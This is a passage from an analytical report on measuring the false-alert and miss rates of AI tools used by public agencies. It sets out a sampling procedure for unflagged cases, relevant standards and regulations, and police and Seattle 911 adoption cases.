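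The 31% depends heavily on how strictly the AI reviewer judged. When Fox and colleagues gave the same model the same suspected errors, it confirmed 9% of them under strict instructions and 79% under lenient ones. The share of re-examined notes counted as containing an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. Two clinicians upheld 32 of 33 errors the model had confirmed, but they also upheld all 13 they saw that it had rejected. Either the strict standard discards many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree with whatever a checker flags. Potts and Sudhof's instructions could matter just as much, but they didn't report a similar test.

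Counting errors per sentence can also make a tool look more reliable than counting them per note. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation in which 1.47% of sentences in AI-written notes were invented. If a note has 25 sentences and the errors are independent, 31% of notes would contain at least one invented sentence.

Buyers can overlook such errors even when they test for them. Ontario tested vendors' AI scribes on two simulated consultations before approving 20 products. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that nine of the 20 invented information, 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, and 17 missed important details about the patient's mental health in at least one test. Accuracy counted for only 4% of the total score, and a vendor could have won approval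 with a zero for accuracy. Two consultations are too few to estimate each product's error rate, but it is worrying that 12 of the 20 recorded the wrong drug.

Ontario's guidelines tell doctors to review every draft, but the province did not require the software to make them confirm that they had. At Davis, the vendor's records show that doctors left 15% of drafts unedited. If those drafts were as likely as the rest to contain a potentially serious error, about 60 of the 7,545 notes went into patients' records with such an error. The real number is probably lower, since doctors have less reason to edit a good draft. But Taylor and colleagues checked only drafts, not the notes that doctors signed.

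## How to collect evidence that shows both kinds of error

To learn both of a tool's error rates, an agency has to check some of the cases the tool did not flag. The police logs and city audits described earlier don't include this check. A random sample of unflagged cases is usually enough for a rough answer. The procedure below would work for mammograms or number plates as well as for benefit claims. The example is a second hypothetical housing office, which also handles 100,000 claims a year but has more fraud than the first.

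### The procedure in eight steps

1. Write down the decision that the evidence has to inform, and what counts as one case. This office is deciding whether to renew its contract, and it agrees in advance to drop the tool if it catches fewer than 40% of frauds. Without a pass mark, people who like the tool can call almost any result good enough. The unit matters too, since counting by the hour instead of by the hospital stay made the sepsis alerts at Tufts Medicine look far less reliable.
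2. Fix the software version and the threshold. If the vendor updates the model in June, the year's results describe a mixture of two tools. An office that wants to compare thresholds should choose one on an early batch of claims and measure its errors on a later batch, since the threshold that did best on the first batch was probably also lucky there.
3. Log every case, including those without an alert. For each claim, the log needs an identifier, the date, the score, the software version and what staff did next. If the software saves only its alerts, nobody can draw a sample of the rest afterwards. Blank entries should stay blank, not turn into "no action taken" as they did in Los Angeles.
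4. Establish the ground truth without using the tool's output. The simplest way is to shuffle flagged and unflagged claims into one pile, remove the scores and have investigators treat them all alike. If flagged claims get a home visit and the others get a quick read, investigators will overlook some of the misses, and the tool will seem more sensitive than it is.
5. Review the alerts, or a random sample if there are too many. Each alert is right, wrong or unresolved. Counting unresolved alerts as right, as London's facial recognition log seems to do, flatters the tool.
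6. Review a random sample of the unflagged cases, and let a computer choose them. Staff who pick the files themselves may go for suspicious ones, which exaggerates the number of misses, or for thin ones that are quick to read, which may hide them.
7. Report the results for each group of people the tool might treat differently, and choose the groups beforehand. An office that compares 20 groups will probably find one that stands out by chance alone.
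8. Repeat the exercise after each update, and every year or so without one, because claimants and frauds change even when the software doesn't.

### What 2,000 unflagged claims reveal

Over the year, the tool flags 1,000 of the 100,000 claims, and investigators find that 400 of those flagged are fraudulent. The office could truthfully announce "400 frauds caught". It then draws a random sample of 2,000 from the 99,000 unflagged claims, and investigators find four frauds among them. Each sampled claim represents 49.5 unflagged claims (99,000 / 2,000), so the tool missed about 4 × 49.5 = 198 frauds.

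| | Fraud present | Fraud absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| **Not flagged** | about 198 | about 98,802 | 99,000 |

Sensitivity is therefore about 400 / 598, or 67%. The tool does much better than chance, since 1,000 claims picked at random would contain only about six frauds. But it misses about one fraud in three, which readers could not have worked out from the announcement.

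The estimate of 198 depends on only four frauds, so chance affects it a lot. A sample of 2,000 unflagged claims would have a 2.5% chance of containing four or more frauds if such samples averaged 1.09, and a 2.5% chance of containing four or fewer if they averaged 10.24. Multiplying both averages by 49.5 gives a 95% interval of about 54 to 507 misses, which puts sensitivity between 44% and 88%.

A bigger sample narrows the interval, but slowly. The table assumes that investigators keep finding two frauds per thousand claims.

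| Unflagged claims reviewed | Frauds found | Estimated misses | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4 | 54 to 507 | 44% to 88% |
| 8,000 | 16 | 113 to 322 | 55% to 78% |
| 20,000 | 40 | 141 to 270 | 60% to 74% |

The smallest sample is enough for this office, because even the bottom of its range is above the 40% pass mark. An office with a pass mark of 55% would have to review about four times as many claims.

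Investigators' mistakes also matter more when frauds are rare. An investigator who wrongly calls one honest claim in 500 a fraud would find four "frauds" in a sample of 2,000 that contained none. A second investigator should therefore recheck every fraud found in the sample, which takes little time because there are so few.

### Who bears the errors

The 600 false alerts are enough to compare groups of claimants, but the four misses are too few. Suppose that disabled people make a fifth of the honest claims but receive 240 of the false alerts. Their false positive rate is 1.2%, compared with 0.45% for everyone else. To compare misses, the office would have to sample a larger share of disabled people's claims.

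The log should also show which errors had consequences. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) calculate a system's expected loss by multiplying the chance that it fails, the chance that a failure leads to harm, and the average harm. If investigators catch 570 of the 600 false alerts before payments stop, 30 households wrongly lose payments. The office can reduce that number by buying better software, but checking alerts more carefully may be cheaper.

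The formula suits false alerts better than misses because it counts harm only when a wrong output leads to an action. A missed tumour, for example, does harm because nobody acts.

### When misses are too rare for a random sample

If only one unflagged case in 50,000 is fraudulent, a sample of 2,000 will almost certainly contain none. By the rule of three, the office could then conclude only that it had missed fewer than about 150 frauds. Four other methods can help, but each has a weakness.

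The office can sample more heavily where misses are likely. Most tools score every case, and many of the missed frauds probably scored just below the threshold. Suppose that 3,000 of the 99,000 unflagged claims have such scores. The office reviews 500 of these, or one in six, and 1,500 of the other 96,000, or one in 64. It finds 25 frauds in the first group and one in the second. Each fraud must count for the number of claims it represents, so the estimate is 25 × 6 + 1 × 64 = 214 misses. Without this weighting, treating the 2,000 reviewed claims as a simple random sample would wrongly give an estimate of 1,287.

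This method is more precise than a simple random sample of the same size. If the two groups contain about 150 and 50 missed frauds, the typical error of the estimate falls from about 100 to about 60. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring claims, where finding one more or one fewer fraud changes the estimate by 64. Skipping those claims would miss the frauds that the tool scored as safe, which may well include a new kind of fraud.

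The office can also plant cases to which it knows the answer. It could submit 100 fake claims modelled on old frauds and withdraw them before any money goes out. If the tool flags 67, its sensitivity for these claims is between 57% and 76%, a much tighter range than the one from 2,000 reviews. The National Physical Laboratory used this method when it had volunteers walk past police cameras. Planted cases may be easier to detect than real ones, because an office can only imitate frauds it already knows about.

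Planted cases can test the human reviewer as well. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Marcus Schabacker, who runs the American healthcare safety organisation ECRI, gives the example of a clinician who must look at each X-ray that AI has interpreted. A brief glance can satisfy the rule, so compliance doesn't show how often reviewers catch serious errors. A hospital could add old X-rays with wrong AI readings to its reviewers' usual work and count how many they correct.

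A third method is to link the tool's results to what happened later. Swedish researchers did this by counting interval cancers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is building a similar system for medical devices in general. It uses health records, billing claims and pharmacy data to find problems that might otherwise go unreported, according to the GAO's *FDA Has Begun Building an Active Postmarket Surveillance System* (2024). A housing office could match old claims against later tax records and prosecutions.

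Linkage takes little work once the records are connected, but results can take years. Frauds that are never discovered don't appear in the records, so linkage gives only a minimum number of misses. Acting on an alert can also change the outcome. If an early alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, the records will make a useful alert look false.

The fourth method estimates how many cases the reviewers themselves overlook. Two investigators read the same batch of claims without consulting each other. The first finds *a* frauds, the second finds *b*, and *m* frauds appear on both lists. If they work independently, the second should find the same share of the first's frauds as of all frauds. So *m*/*a* equals *b* divided by the total, which gives

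$$\text{estimated total} = \frac{a\,b}{m}$$

Suppose the first investigator finds 30 frauds and the second finds 40, including 24 that the first also found. The formula gives an estimated total of 30 × 40 / 24 = 50 frauds. Together they found 46, so they probably missed about four. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in the next.

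The assumption of independence is often wrong. Two investigators with the same training will tend to catch the same blatant frauds and miss the same subtle ones. If the batch contained another 30 frauds that neither could have recognised, their lists would be unchanged and the formula would still give 50, although the true total was 80. The estimate will instead be too high if one investigator specialises in forged leases and the other in hidden income, because their lists will overlap little. The method works best with reviewers who use different sources of information but could each find any kind of fraud.

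### Running the tool silently first

The best time to collect this evidence is before anyone acts on the tool's alerts. For a few months, staff work as before while the software scores every case and saves the results where they can't see them. Investigators then review the alerts and a sample of the cases the tool didn't flag. Since staff didn't see the scores, the tool can't have influenced their decisions or the ground truth. Tufts Medicine and Mass General Brigham tested Epic's sepsis model this way.

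A silent run also shows what the tool would add to existing checks. Suppose the second housing office had run its tool silently that year, and its existing checks had found 250 frauds, 190 of which the tool also flagged. The tool would then have found 210 extra frauds, along with 600 false alerts. That is about three false alerts for each extra fraud, twice the ratio for all 400 frauds it flagged. The tool would also have missed 60 frauds that the existing checks found, which is a good reason to keep those checks.

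The staff and the tool can also serve as the two reviewers in the formula. With *a* = 400, *b* = 250 and *m* = 190, the estimated total is 526 frauds, and the tool's estimated sensitivity is 76%. This is higher than the 67% from the random sample, perhaps because staff and software both tend to catch blatant frauds. The difference could also be due to chance.

A silent run can't show how staff will respond to alerts. Staff may ignore the alerts, or may check unflagged claims less carefully because they trust the software. Measuring this requires a small live trial afterwards, with a comparison group if possible. If the tool is good, the silent run also delays its benefits. A hospital may be uncomfortable storing unseen warnings for patients who then become seriously ill, so it should decide beforehand how long the run will last and what early result would end it.

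### Cases that stay unresolved

Some cases remain unresolved after a careful review, for example because a tenant has moved away or a scan is too blurred to read. An agency that drops these cases assumes they resemble the rest, which may be untrue because people who commit fraud are probably harder to trace. It is safer to calculate each rate twice, first as if all the unresolved cases were real and then as if none were. Srivastava and Sah cite the economist Charles Manski's work on bounds of this kind.

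If 50 of the 600 alerts that investigators did not confirm are really unresolved, the share of correct alerts is between 40% and 45%, a range that hardly matters to the office. But if ten of the 2,000 sampled claims are also unresolved, the sample contains between four and 14 frauds, and the estimated number of missed frauds is between 198 and 693. With sampling error included, sensitivity could be between 26% and 89%.

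Those ten claims have such a large effect because each represents 49.5 others. They also reverse the office's decision, since 26% is below the 40% pass mark. The office should work hard to resolve those ten before it reviews another thousand claims.

### A one-page report

The results fit on one page. This table shows what the office would publish if it could resolve none of the 60 cases. The version number, threshold and cost are invented, like the rest.

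| Item | Result for the year |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to renew the contract; pass mark of 40% sensitivity |
| Version and threshold | Version 3.2, alerts at a score of 80 or more, unchanged all year |
| Cases | 100,000 claims |
| Alerts | 1,000 |
| True alerts | 400 |
| False alerts | 550 |
| Unresolved alerts | 50 |
| Unflagged claims reviewed | 2,000 at random: 4 frauds, 1,986 honest, 10 unresolved |
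| Estimated misses | 198 (54 to 507) if the unresolved claims are honest |
| Sensitivity | 67% (44% to 88%) if all unresolved cases are honest; 26% to 89% whatever they are |
| Comparison | Existing checks found 250 frauds, 190 of them also flagged by the tool |
| Cost | Licence fee, plus 2,250 hours to review 3,000 claims |
| Who checked | City auditor's staff, without seeing the scores; no part for the vendor |

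A second page could give the same counts for each group of claimants. Counts are more useful than percentages because readers can calculate any rate from them and spot mistakes like those in the London and Essex police logs.

After an update, the office can run the new version on the 3,000 claims that investigators have already reviewed and learn within a day whether it still flags the 400 known frauds. But those are the frauds that the old version was good at finding, so a new version that finds different ones would look worse than it is. The office therefore also has to review some claims that only the new version flags.

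### What standards and regulators ask for

Medical researchers have the most detailed standards. STARD-AI is a checklist for studies that measure how accurately an AI tool diagnoses a condition. Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues developed it with more than 240 people from around the world (*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, 2025). The checklist has 40 items, 14 of them new and four revised for AI (*AUDIT-AI — STARD-AI 2025 reporting checklist*).

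Several items match steps in the procedure above. Researchers must state the software version and the threshold, and whether they chose the threshold in advance. They must say whether the people who established the ground truth had seen the tool's results, and how they handled unclear and missing results. They must also publish a table comparing the tool's results with the ground truth, with confidence intervals, and say whether the tool's outputs are stored so that others can audit them.

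Researchers can use STARD-AI to report what they did, but the checklist can't ensure that they did it well. Its item on errors and bias covers details of such analyses only "if undertaken". One research team attached a completed checklist, *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, to its study but gave no page reference for the intended sample size, the analysis of errors and bias, or whether outputs can be audited, though readers can at least see from these blanks what to ask about.

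DECIDE-AI covers the next stage, when clinicians first use a tool on real patients at a small scale. Vasey (2022) describes it as 27 minimum reporting items that 151 experts from 18 countries agreed on. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces the checklist, which includes current practice, the intended users and how the tool will fit into patients' care. These items make it a natural guide for the live trial that follows a silent run. Both checklists apply to published studies, so a hospital that simply buys a tool and switches it on doesn't need to consult either.

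Laws and government policies cover more tools but give less detail about method. Under Article 72 of the EU AI Act, companies that provide high-risk AI systems must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime. The official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* doesn't mention misses, sampling or error rates. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, and it could use them to ask for a sample of unflagged cases.

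Article 72 makes the provider responsible for monitoring, but the agency that uses the tool usually holds the evidence. The provider may rely on data from that agency, but the duty excludes "sensitive operational data" held by police. A company that sells facial recognition could therefore struggle to learn how often its product fails when police use it.

American federal agencies follow a memo from the White House budget office, Vought (2025), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a tool before using it, compare its expected benefits with those of existing processes, analyse its costs, and have someone who did not help develop the tool review the assessment. They must stop using any tool that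 doesn't comply.

Those requirements cover much of the procedure. For tools already in use, though, the memo requires testing and "periodic human review" where feasible, but doesn't specify which cases to review. An agency that reviewed only its alerts could apparently comply without ever counting a miss. Limited pilot programmes are exempt from the minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, but must still apply the practices where practicable. This exemption is unfortunate because a pilot is the easiest time to run a tool silently. The chief AI officer can also waive requirements for a particular tool, but the agency must normally publish a summary of the reasons.

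The FDA is still working out how to monitor medical AI. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the agency noted that companies test many devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions. It asked hospitals and companies what they measure, which data they use and what prompts them to investigate further. In January 2025 it had published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lifetime, and in October 2026 it still listed finishing that guidance as a priority for the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). An FDA discussion paper (2026) on generative AI devices also asks for views on monitoring them after sale.

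In late 2026, ECRI (2026) announced that the FDA had contracted it to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that ECRI will analyse more than 12 months of data and publish the results on dashboards, but will be recruiting hospitals until March 2027. The value of the dashboards will depend on whether those hospitals check cases that the devices did not flag.

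Much of this evidence is still missing when AI tools go on sale. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and published papers for every AI device that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. He could link only 34 to a registered trial that followed patients forward in time, and three to a study of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Companies may have run other studies that he could not link to a device, but there would have to be very many to change this conclusion.

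### Cost, privacy and secrecy

The most common objection is cost, and it is partly justified. The American Hospital Association wrote its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health organisations, many of which have no spare staff to audit software. The association asked the FDA to focus on higher-risk devices and to address shortages of resources, according to the trade magazine 24x7. That is reasonable, because a tool that suggests appointment times doesn't need the same checks as one that looks for sepsis.

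For the housing office, reviewing 2,000 unflagged claims at 45 minutes each takes 1,500 hours, a little less than a year's work for one person. The office could spread this over the year at about 40 claims a week. A larger agency needs to do hardly any more work, because the precision of an estimated rate depends almost entirely on the sample size. An office with a million claims would learn its miss rate about as precisely from 2,000 reviews as an office with 100,000 claims would. Large agencies and national vendors therefore have the least justification for skipping the review.

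Small hospitals can pool their reviews. If ten hospitals use the same version of a tool at the same threshold and each reviews 200 cases, together they have a sample of 2,000. A hospital where the tool does badly might not show up in the average, but 200 cases would have been too few for any of the ten to measure its own misses anyway. The American Medical Informatics Association supports sharing data between institutions for combined reporting, according to its *Washington Download* (2025).

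Manufacturers have made a related objection, that they already have systems for monitoring quality. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes a submission that lists customer feedback, complaint handling and control of faulty products among these systems. They are good places to record AI errors, and using them avoids duplicate paperwork. But complaints reveal very few misses, as the first housing office would have found, so a manufacturer would have to add a sample of unflagged cases to its existing system.

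Privacy is a harder problem. Investigators read the files of 1,996 people whom nobody suspected to find four frauds, and a home visit would be more intrusive. The office can reduce the harm by removing names, starting with records it already holds, and visiting only when those leave real doubt. It should also tell claimants that it checks some claims at random. It has to decide in advance what to do about any fraud it finds, and a hospital that finds a missed tumour must tell the patient.

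Some ways of collecting this evidence invade privacy too much. Police could measure how often facial recognition misses people by keeping images of everyone who walks past the cameras and identifying a sample of them later, but that would mean tracking people who have done nothing wrong. Deleting the images and sending volunteers past the cameras is much better.

Agencies also worry that publishing error rates will help criminals. A fraudster who reads that the tool misses a third of frauds might feel encouraged, but the figure doesn't show him how to avoid detection. Details of which frauds the tool misses are more sensitive, and the office can show those to an auditor without publishing them. The threshold reveals little unless someone can also see the scores, and London's police already publish their threshold.

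Vendors may refuse to explain how their models work, but the procedure doesn't require them to, because it compares the tool's outputs with the facts. The White House memo likewise tells agencies that lack access to the code or data to query the service and observe its outputs. Buyers do need the right to save every score, publish the results and hear about updates before they take effect. These rights are easiest to obtain before signing the contract.

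## How success stories affect adoption where the stakes are high

A buyer who has just heard how police used a camera to catch a murderer may not think to ask for a sample of the cases the camera missed. Psychologists have often tested whether stories persuade people more than statistics do, but the evidence on whether stories determine what police forces, hospitals and fire departments buy comes mostly from a handful of cases.

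### Stories against statistics

On average, statistics are slightly more persuasive than stories. In 1997, Allen and Preiss combined 15 studies comparing the two kinds of evidence and found a correlation of 0.101 in favour of statistics. If one person reads a statistical message and another reads a story, the person who reads the statistics will be more persuaded in about 56% of such pairs, where 50% would mean no difference.

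Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020) combined 61 papers in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* and found that whether stories or statistics are more persuasive depends on how emotionally engaged people are. Stories are more persuasive when a threat is severe, or when the issue is medical or affects the person deciding. Statistics are more persuasive under the opposite conditions.

A hospital manager choosing a sepsis alarm fits both sides of that distinction, because sepsis is a severe threat to health but the manager is choosing for patients. In Booth's *UTA study* (2020), Ritesh Saini, one of the researchers, says that people make "more fact-based decisions when choosing for others". His colleague Traci Freling adds that people are especially likely to dismiss facts about something they have experienced themselves. Error rates may therefore be less likely to sway a police chief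 whose own officers caught a rapist with a new camera than one who read about the arrest.

Statistics are also more likely to persuade people in these experiments than in real life, where they are often missing. A researcher can show one group a story and another group a statistic. A city council that hears about 35 solved murders often has no statistic to weigh against them, so even sensible councillors end up relying on the story.

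### How far one case should move a buyer

A success story is weak evidence that a tool is good. In the first hypothetical housing office, even a tool that flagged claims at random had a 63% chance of at least one success in its first year. A good tool would almost certainly have one. A buyer who initially thought the tool equally likely to be good or useless should therefore be 61% confident (1 / 1.63) that it is good after hearing of a success. In an office with five times as many claims, the useless tool would have a 99% chance of at least one success, so the buyer's confidence should rise only from 50% to 50.2%.

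Vivid stories of failure can be as uninformative as success stories. Suppose that a good facial recognition system wrongly flags one face in 100,000 and a bad one flags one in 1,000. Over a million faces, the good system raises about ten false alerts and the bad one about a thousand. Either could lead to a news story about an innocent person whom the police stopped on the way to work, and the story alone wouldn't show which kind of system was used.

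A buyer can adopt a poor tool because of a vivid success or reject a good one because of a vivid failure. The second mistake is harder to discover, because an agency that drops a good plate reader will have no record of the stolen cars the reader would have found, while an agency that keeps a poor tool can count its false alerts.

### After seeing a mistake

People can lose faith in software even when it does better than they do. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to make forecasts, such as using business students' applications to predict how well they would do. Some participants first watched a statistical model make forecasts. Everyone then chose whether to stake a bonus on the model or on a person. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person.

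Later research is more encouraging for an agency that wants to publish its tool's errors. In 2018, the same three researchers reported that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that ordinary people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Experienced forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, and their accuracy suffered.

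The 2018 result may help explain why agencies so often stress that a human makes the final decision. Staff could be more tolerant of a tool's mistakes if they can overrule it, whether or not they catch many of them. But these experiments mostly involved individuals making simple estimates. Agencies buy tools through committees, over months, with budgets and lawyers involved, and a chief who has to defend the purchase in public may react quite differently to an error.

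### What four police forces decided

Four forces had to decide what to do with a tool after evidence about it came in.

| Force | Evidence | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Transport Police | No correct match in a six-month trial | Extended the trial and added Underground stations | To see how the cameras perform in a different setting |
| Los Angeles police | An audit that found 161 alerts based on wrong records | Let the Flock contract lapse | The system needed reconsidering |
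| Roseville police | A review that found 71% of alerts came from misread plates | Kept the cameras | They help to solve crimes, and officers verify plates |
| Essex Police | A regulator's audit and two accuracy tests | Paused, then resumed | The pause allowed for the audit |

British Transport Police expanded its trial of live facial recognition despite having the worst results. The force announced the trial after a mass stabbing, according to Biometric Update's *British Transport Police to trial live facial recognition on railway stations*. The attack may have influenced the decision, though the timing doesn't prove a connection. By 24 June 2026, Big Brother Watch was publicising the lack of correct alerts. On 10 August, the force announced in *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations* that the trial would continue until November. It wanted to learn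 how the technology performs in a different transport environment, according to Police Professional's *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (2026).

Carter reports that the first six months cost £320,786 in equipment hire and staffing for 18 deployments, or about £17,800 each. Four more months at that rate would cost about £214,000. That could be worth spending to find out why the first six months produced no matches, but moving to another station won't explain it.

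In *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, Jaffer (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the force had set "a deliberately high threshold" to avoid misidentifying people. The threshold does little to explain the lack of matches, because the Metropolitan Police use the same one and get about 300 alerts a month, nearly all correct. The spokesperson also said officers had made 13 arrests during the deployments without help from the cameras, and had arrested four people because other forces wanted them. The cameras probably could not have flagged those four, because the station watchlist covered only people of interest to British Transport Police. Broadening the watchlist seems more likely to produce matches than moving to a different station, although it would also bring more false alerts.

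British Transport Police left the 13 arrests out of their facial recognition figures and attributed a fall in crime to "the broader policing activity and increased officer presence". The Metropolitan Police also combined cameras with extra officers in Croydon, but gave the cameras some of the credit.

It can be reasonable to persist with a tool after a bad trial. When the Metropolitan Police began using live facial recognition regularly in 2020, three years of trials had led to only eight arrests, according to The Independent. The first regular deployment, outside Stratford station, produced no alerts. Five years later the force was making nearly a thousand arrests a year with the cameras. Had it given up in 2020, it would have lost the arrests that depended on the cameras, though we don't know how many did. But this is a single case, and we hear about it because the cameras eventually found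 people.

London's forces have expanded their use of facial recognition after both poor and good results. After its favourable report in 2025, the Metropolitan Police said it would be "scaling up", according to the BBC, and it kept the fixed cameras in Croydon when the pilot there ended. If an agency would expand whatever a trial found, the trial isn't informing the decision. Two forces are too few to establish a pattern, but a pass mark set in advance would remove the suspicion that expansion doesn't depend on the results. Fraser Sampson, a former biometrics commissioner quoted by Carter, suggests an obvious one: "Success for the police trying to catch people means people being caught."

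In Los Angeles, by contrast, the inspector general recommended that the police suspend new plate-reader contracts and cameras, seek the public's views, and reassess vendors and data practices. The department let its Flock contract expire and said it would sign no new ones before a full audit, according to 404 Media, which calls the department the largest American police force to drop the company.

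Los Angeles's decision to drop Flock doesn't fit the evidence very well. Out-of-date records, not Flock's cameras, caused the 161 alerts, and the audit gave no outcomes for alerts from Flock's cameras, so it doesn't show whether the tool was good or poor. The inspector general's concerns about who can see the data may justify the decision anyway, but they are separate from accuracy.

Roseville kept its cameras because they helped solve crimes that might otherwise have gone unsolved, according to Carscoops' *This California City's AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong*. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of success stories influencing a decision. The police received about four correct alerts a week, but nobody has published how many of those cars they would have found without the cameras. The decision is still defensible because officers must verify each plate, which keeps the harm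 from false alerts small.

Essex Police came closest to basing its decision on evidence. Biometric Update reports that the force paused its use of facial recognition cameras for an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, while Liberty Investigates linked the pause to a study that found racial bias. When the force resumed in April 2026, it had two measurements of how many listed people the cameras recognise, which few other forces have. Corsight, the vendor, says that officers could not have made the 143 interventions since the restart with their former approach. Comparing the cameras with the former approach is right, but the comparison should include published figures and come from someone other than the vendor.

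Success stories were not the main stated reason in three of these four decisions. But all four forces already had the tool and some evidence about it. Stories probably matter more at the first purchase, when a buyer may have little other evidence.

### Seattle's 911 calls

Seattle's fire department became a showcase for its software supplier, the Danish company Corti, before the department could show that callers were better off. Corti's software listens to 911 medical calls. Since December 2023 it has prompted dispatchers to transfer some callers to a Texas nurse line for people with minor problems, run by the city's ambulance contractor. Beekman's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* puts the cost at about $260,000 a year. A false positive here is a prompt to transfer someone who needs an ambulance quickly.

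In 2019, a technology officer in the city government warned the department that using AI on medical calls could worsen bias. FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) lists accents, disabilities and race among the risks she raised. She recommended safeguards, including a plan to tell the public, but these recommendations "apparently went almost nowhere", according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). The department used the live prompts for more than two years without telling callers.

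In a 2024 press release from Corti, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the technology with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. A department spokesperson corrected this to 32% in May 2026, after questions from The Seattle Times. Neither figure measures success, because the software prompts dispatchers to send more callers to the nurses, and the number could have risen just as much if it had chosen callers at random.

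Sayre had also hoped the prompts would make dispatchers more consistent with one another, but they didn't. He still told a symposium in 2025 that "we have now validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to use it for more serious calls. The department's assistant chief told Beekman that it had no metrics to share on whether outcomes for callers had improved, though the department may have had good reasons to think the system worked.

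The city doesn't track how long patients wait for ambulances that the nurses order, because the contract has exempted those ambulances from time standards and tracking since 2022. That year Pamela Hogan, 71, waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after a transfer to the nurse line, and she later died. Her case isn't evidence against the AI prompts, which began the following year, but it shows how much harm a wrong transfer can do. A councillor pointed out that the city can't tell whether her wait was unusual (Beekman, *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*).

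Meanwhile, the success story spread through the department's tours and demonstrations for visitors from the Coast Guard, Dallas, Alaska and Taiwan, and through a promotional video featuring its lead dispatcher. Corti's chief executive wrote that cities like Seattle had integrated AI into emergency dispatch since 2019, although Seattle at first used it only to check completed calls. Danish studies had found that Corti's software detected cardiac arrest in calls faster than dispatchers did, but with more false positives. Good results at detecting cardiac arrest don't carry over to the different task of deciding who can safely wait.

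The Seattle case shows how an unmeasured benefit can reach other buyers as if it were proven, but it is unknown whether any of the visitors bought the software because of what they saw.

### What buyers ask for

The Seattle Fire Department is now trying a second Corti product, an app that transcribes conversations between medics and patients. This time it published an assessment, and medics tell patients about the app and leave it off if a patient objects. The *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) cites no study in response to the city's request for "any data or research demonstrating the anticipated benefits", and says instead that hospitals and doctors' offices have used the software for many years. In the answer on metrics, the department says that it and Corti will analyse the results together.

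Other hospitals' use of a tool is some evidence that it works, but those hospitals may also have adopted it because others had. The pilot could still produce better evidence. Medics will keep writing their own notes, which the assessment treats as the "source of truth", so an evaluator could count what the app left out or invented. Medics would need to finish their notes before reading the app's version.

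When Ontario bought AI scribes, accuracy counted for only 4% of the evaluation score, which suggests that buyers' scoring rules can do as much damage as a persuasive story.

Surveys of adoption are less informative. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of American 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on answers from 740 emergency communications staff. That figure includes centres that are only considering a tool, and it doesn't show what convinced the others to use or pilot one. Respondents thought AI should start with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, which is a sensible way to limit the harm from errors.

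The public may be more demanding. In an Opinium poll that Jaffer describes, 70% of Londoners supported some police use of facial recognition, but more than half wanted it only with a clear public benefit and strong safeguards. A company that sells facial verification commissioned the poll, so the poll's wording deserves some caution.

There is little causal evidence that success stories drive purchases. The experiments show that stories can persuade people in some circumstances, and the cases show that agencies and vendors use them, but neither shows what a buyer would have done without the story. To find out, researchers could send one randomly chosen group of police chiefs a brochure about a solved murder and another group the same brochure with counts of false alerts and misses, then record who asks for a quote. If 30% of the first group and 20% of the second would ask, a study with about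 300 chiefs in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### How a tool becomes hard to drop

The first purchase matters more if it is hard to reverse. Contracts might make it so, but the cases are mixed. Los Angeles could leave by letting its contract expire. British Transport Police hired their equipment and could presumably have returned it in July, so a long contract probably doesn't explain why they carried on. In Seattle, the ambulance contractor signed a new five-year contract in 2025, before the council had examined the nurse line. That contract covers the ambulances and nurses, not the software, but the fire chief, Harold Scoggins, says that tracking the waits would now require the company's agreement. The city therefore can't easily measure what happens to the callers the software picks out.

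Changed routines make a tool harder to drop in some places than in others. Around 2019, years before the live prompts began, Seattle rebuilt its whole process for taking 911 calls with custom software from Corti. Removing the prompts might be easy, but removing the supplier would mean rebuilding that process. Los Angeles had a smaller version of this problem because its police read Axon's data through Flock's system. Essex had little trouble stopping and restarting its use of camera vans because they supplement ordinary patrols.

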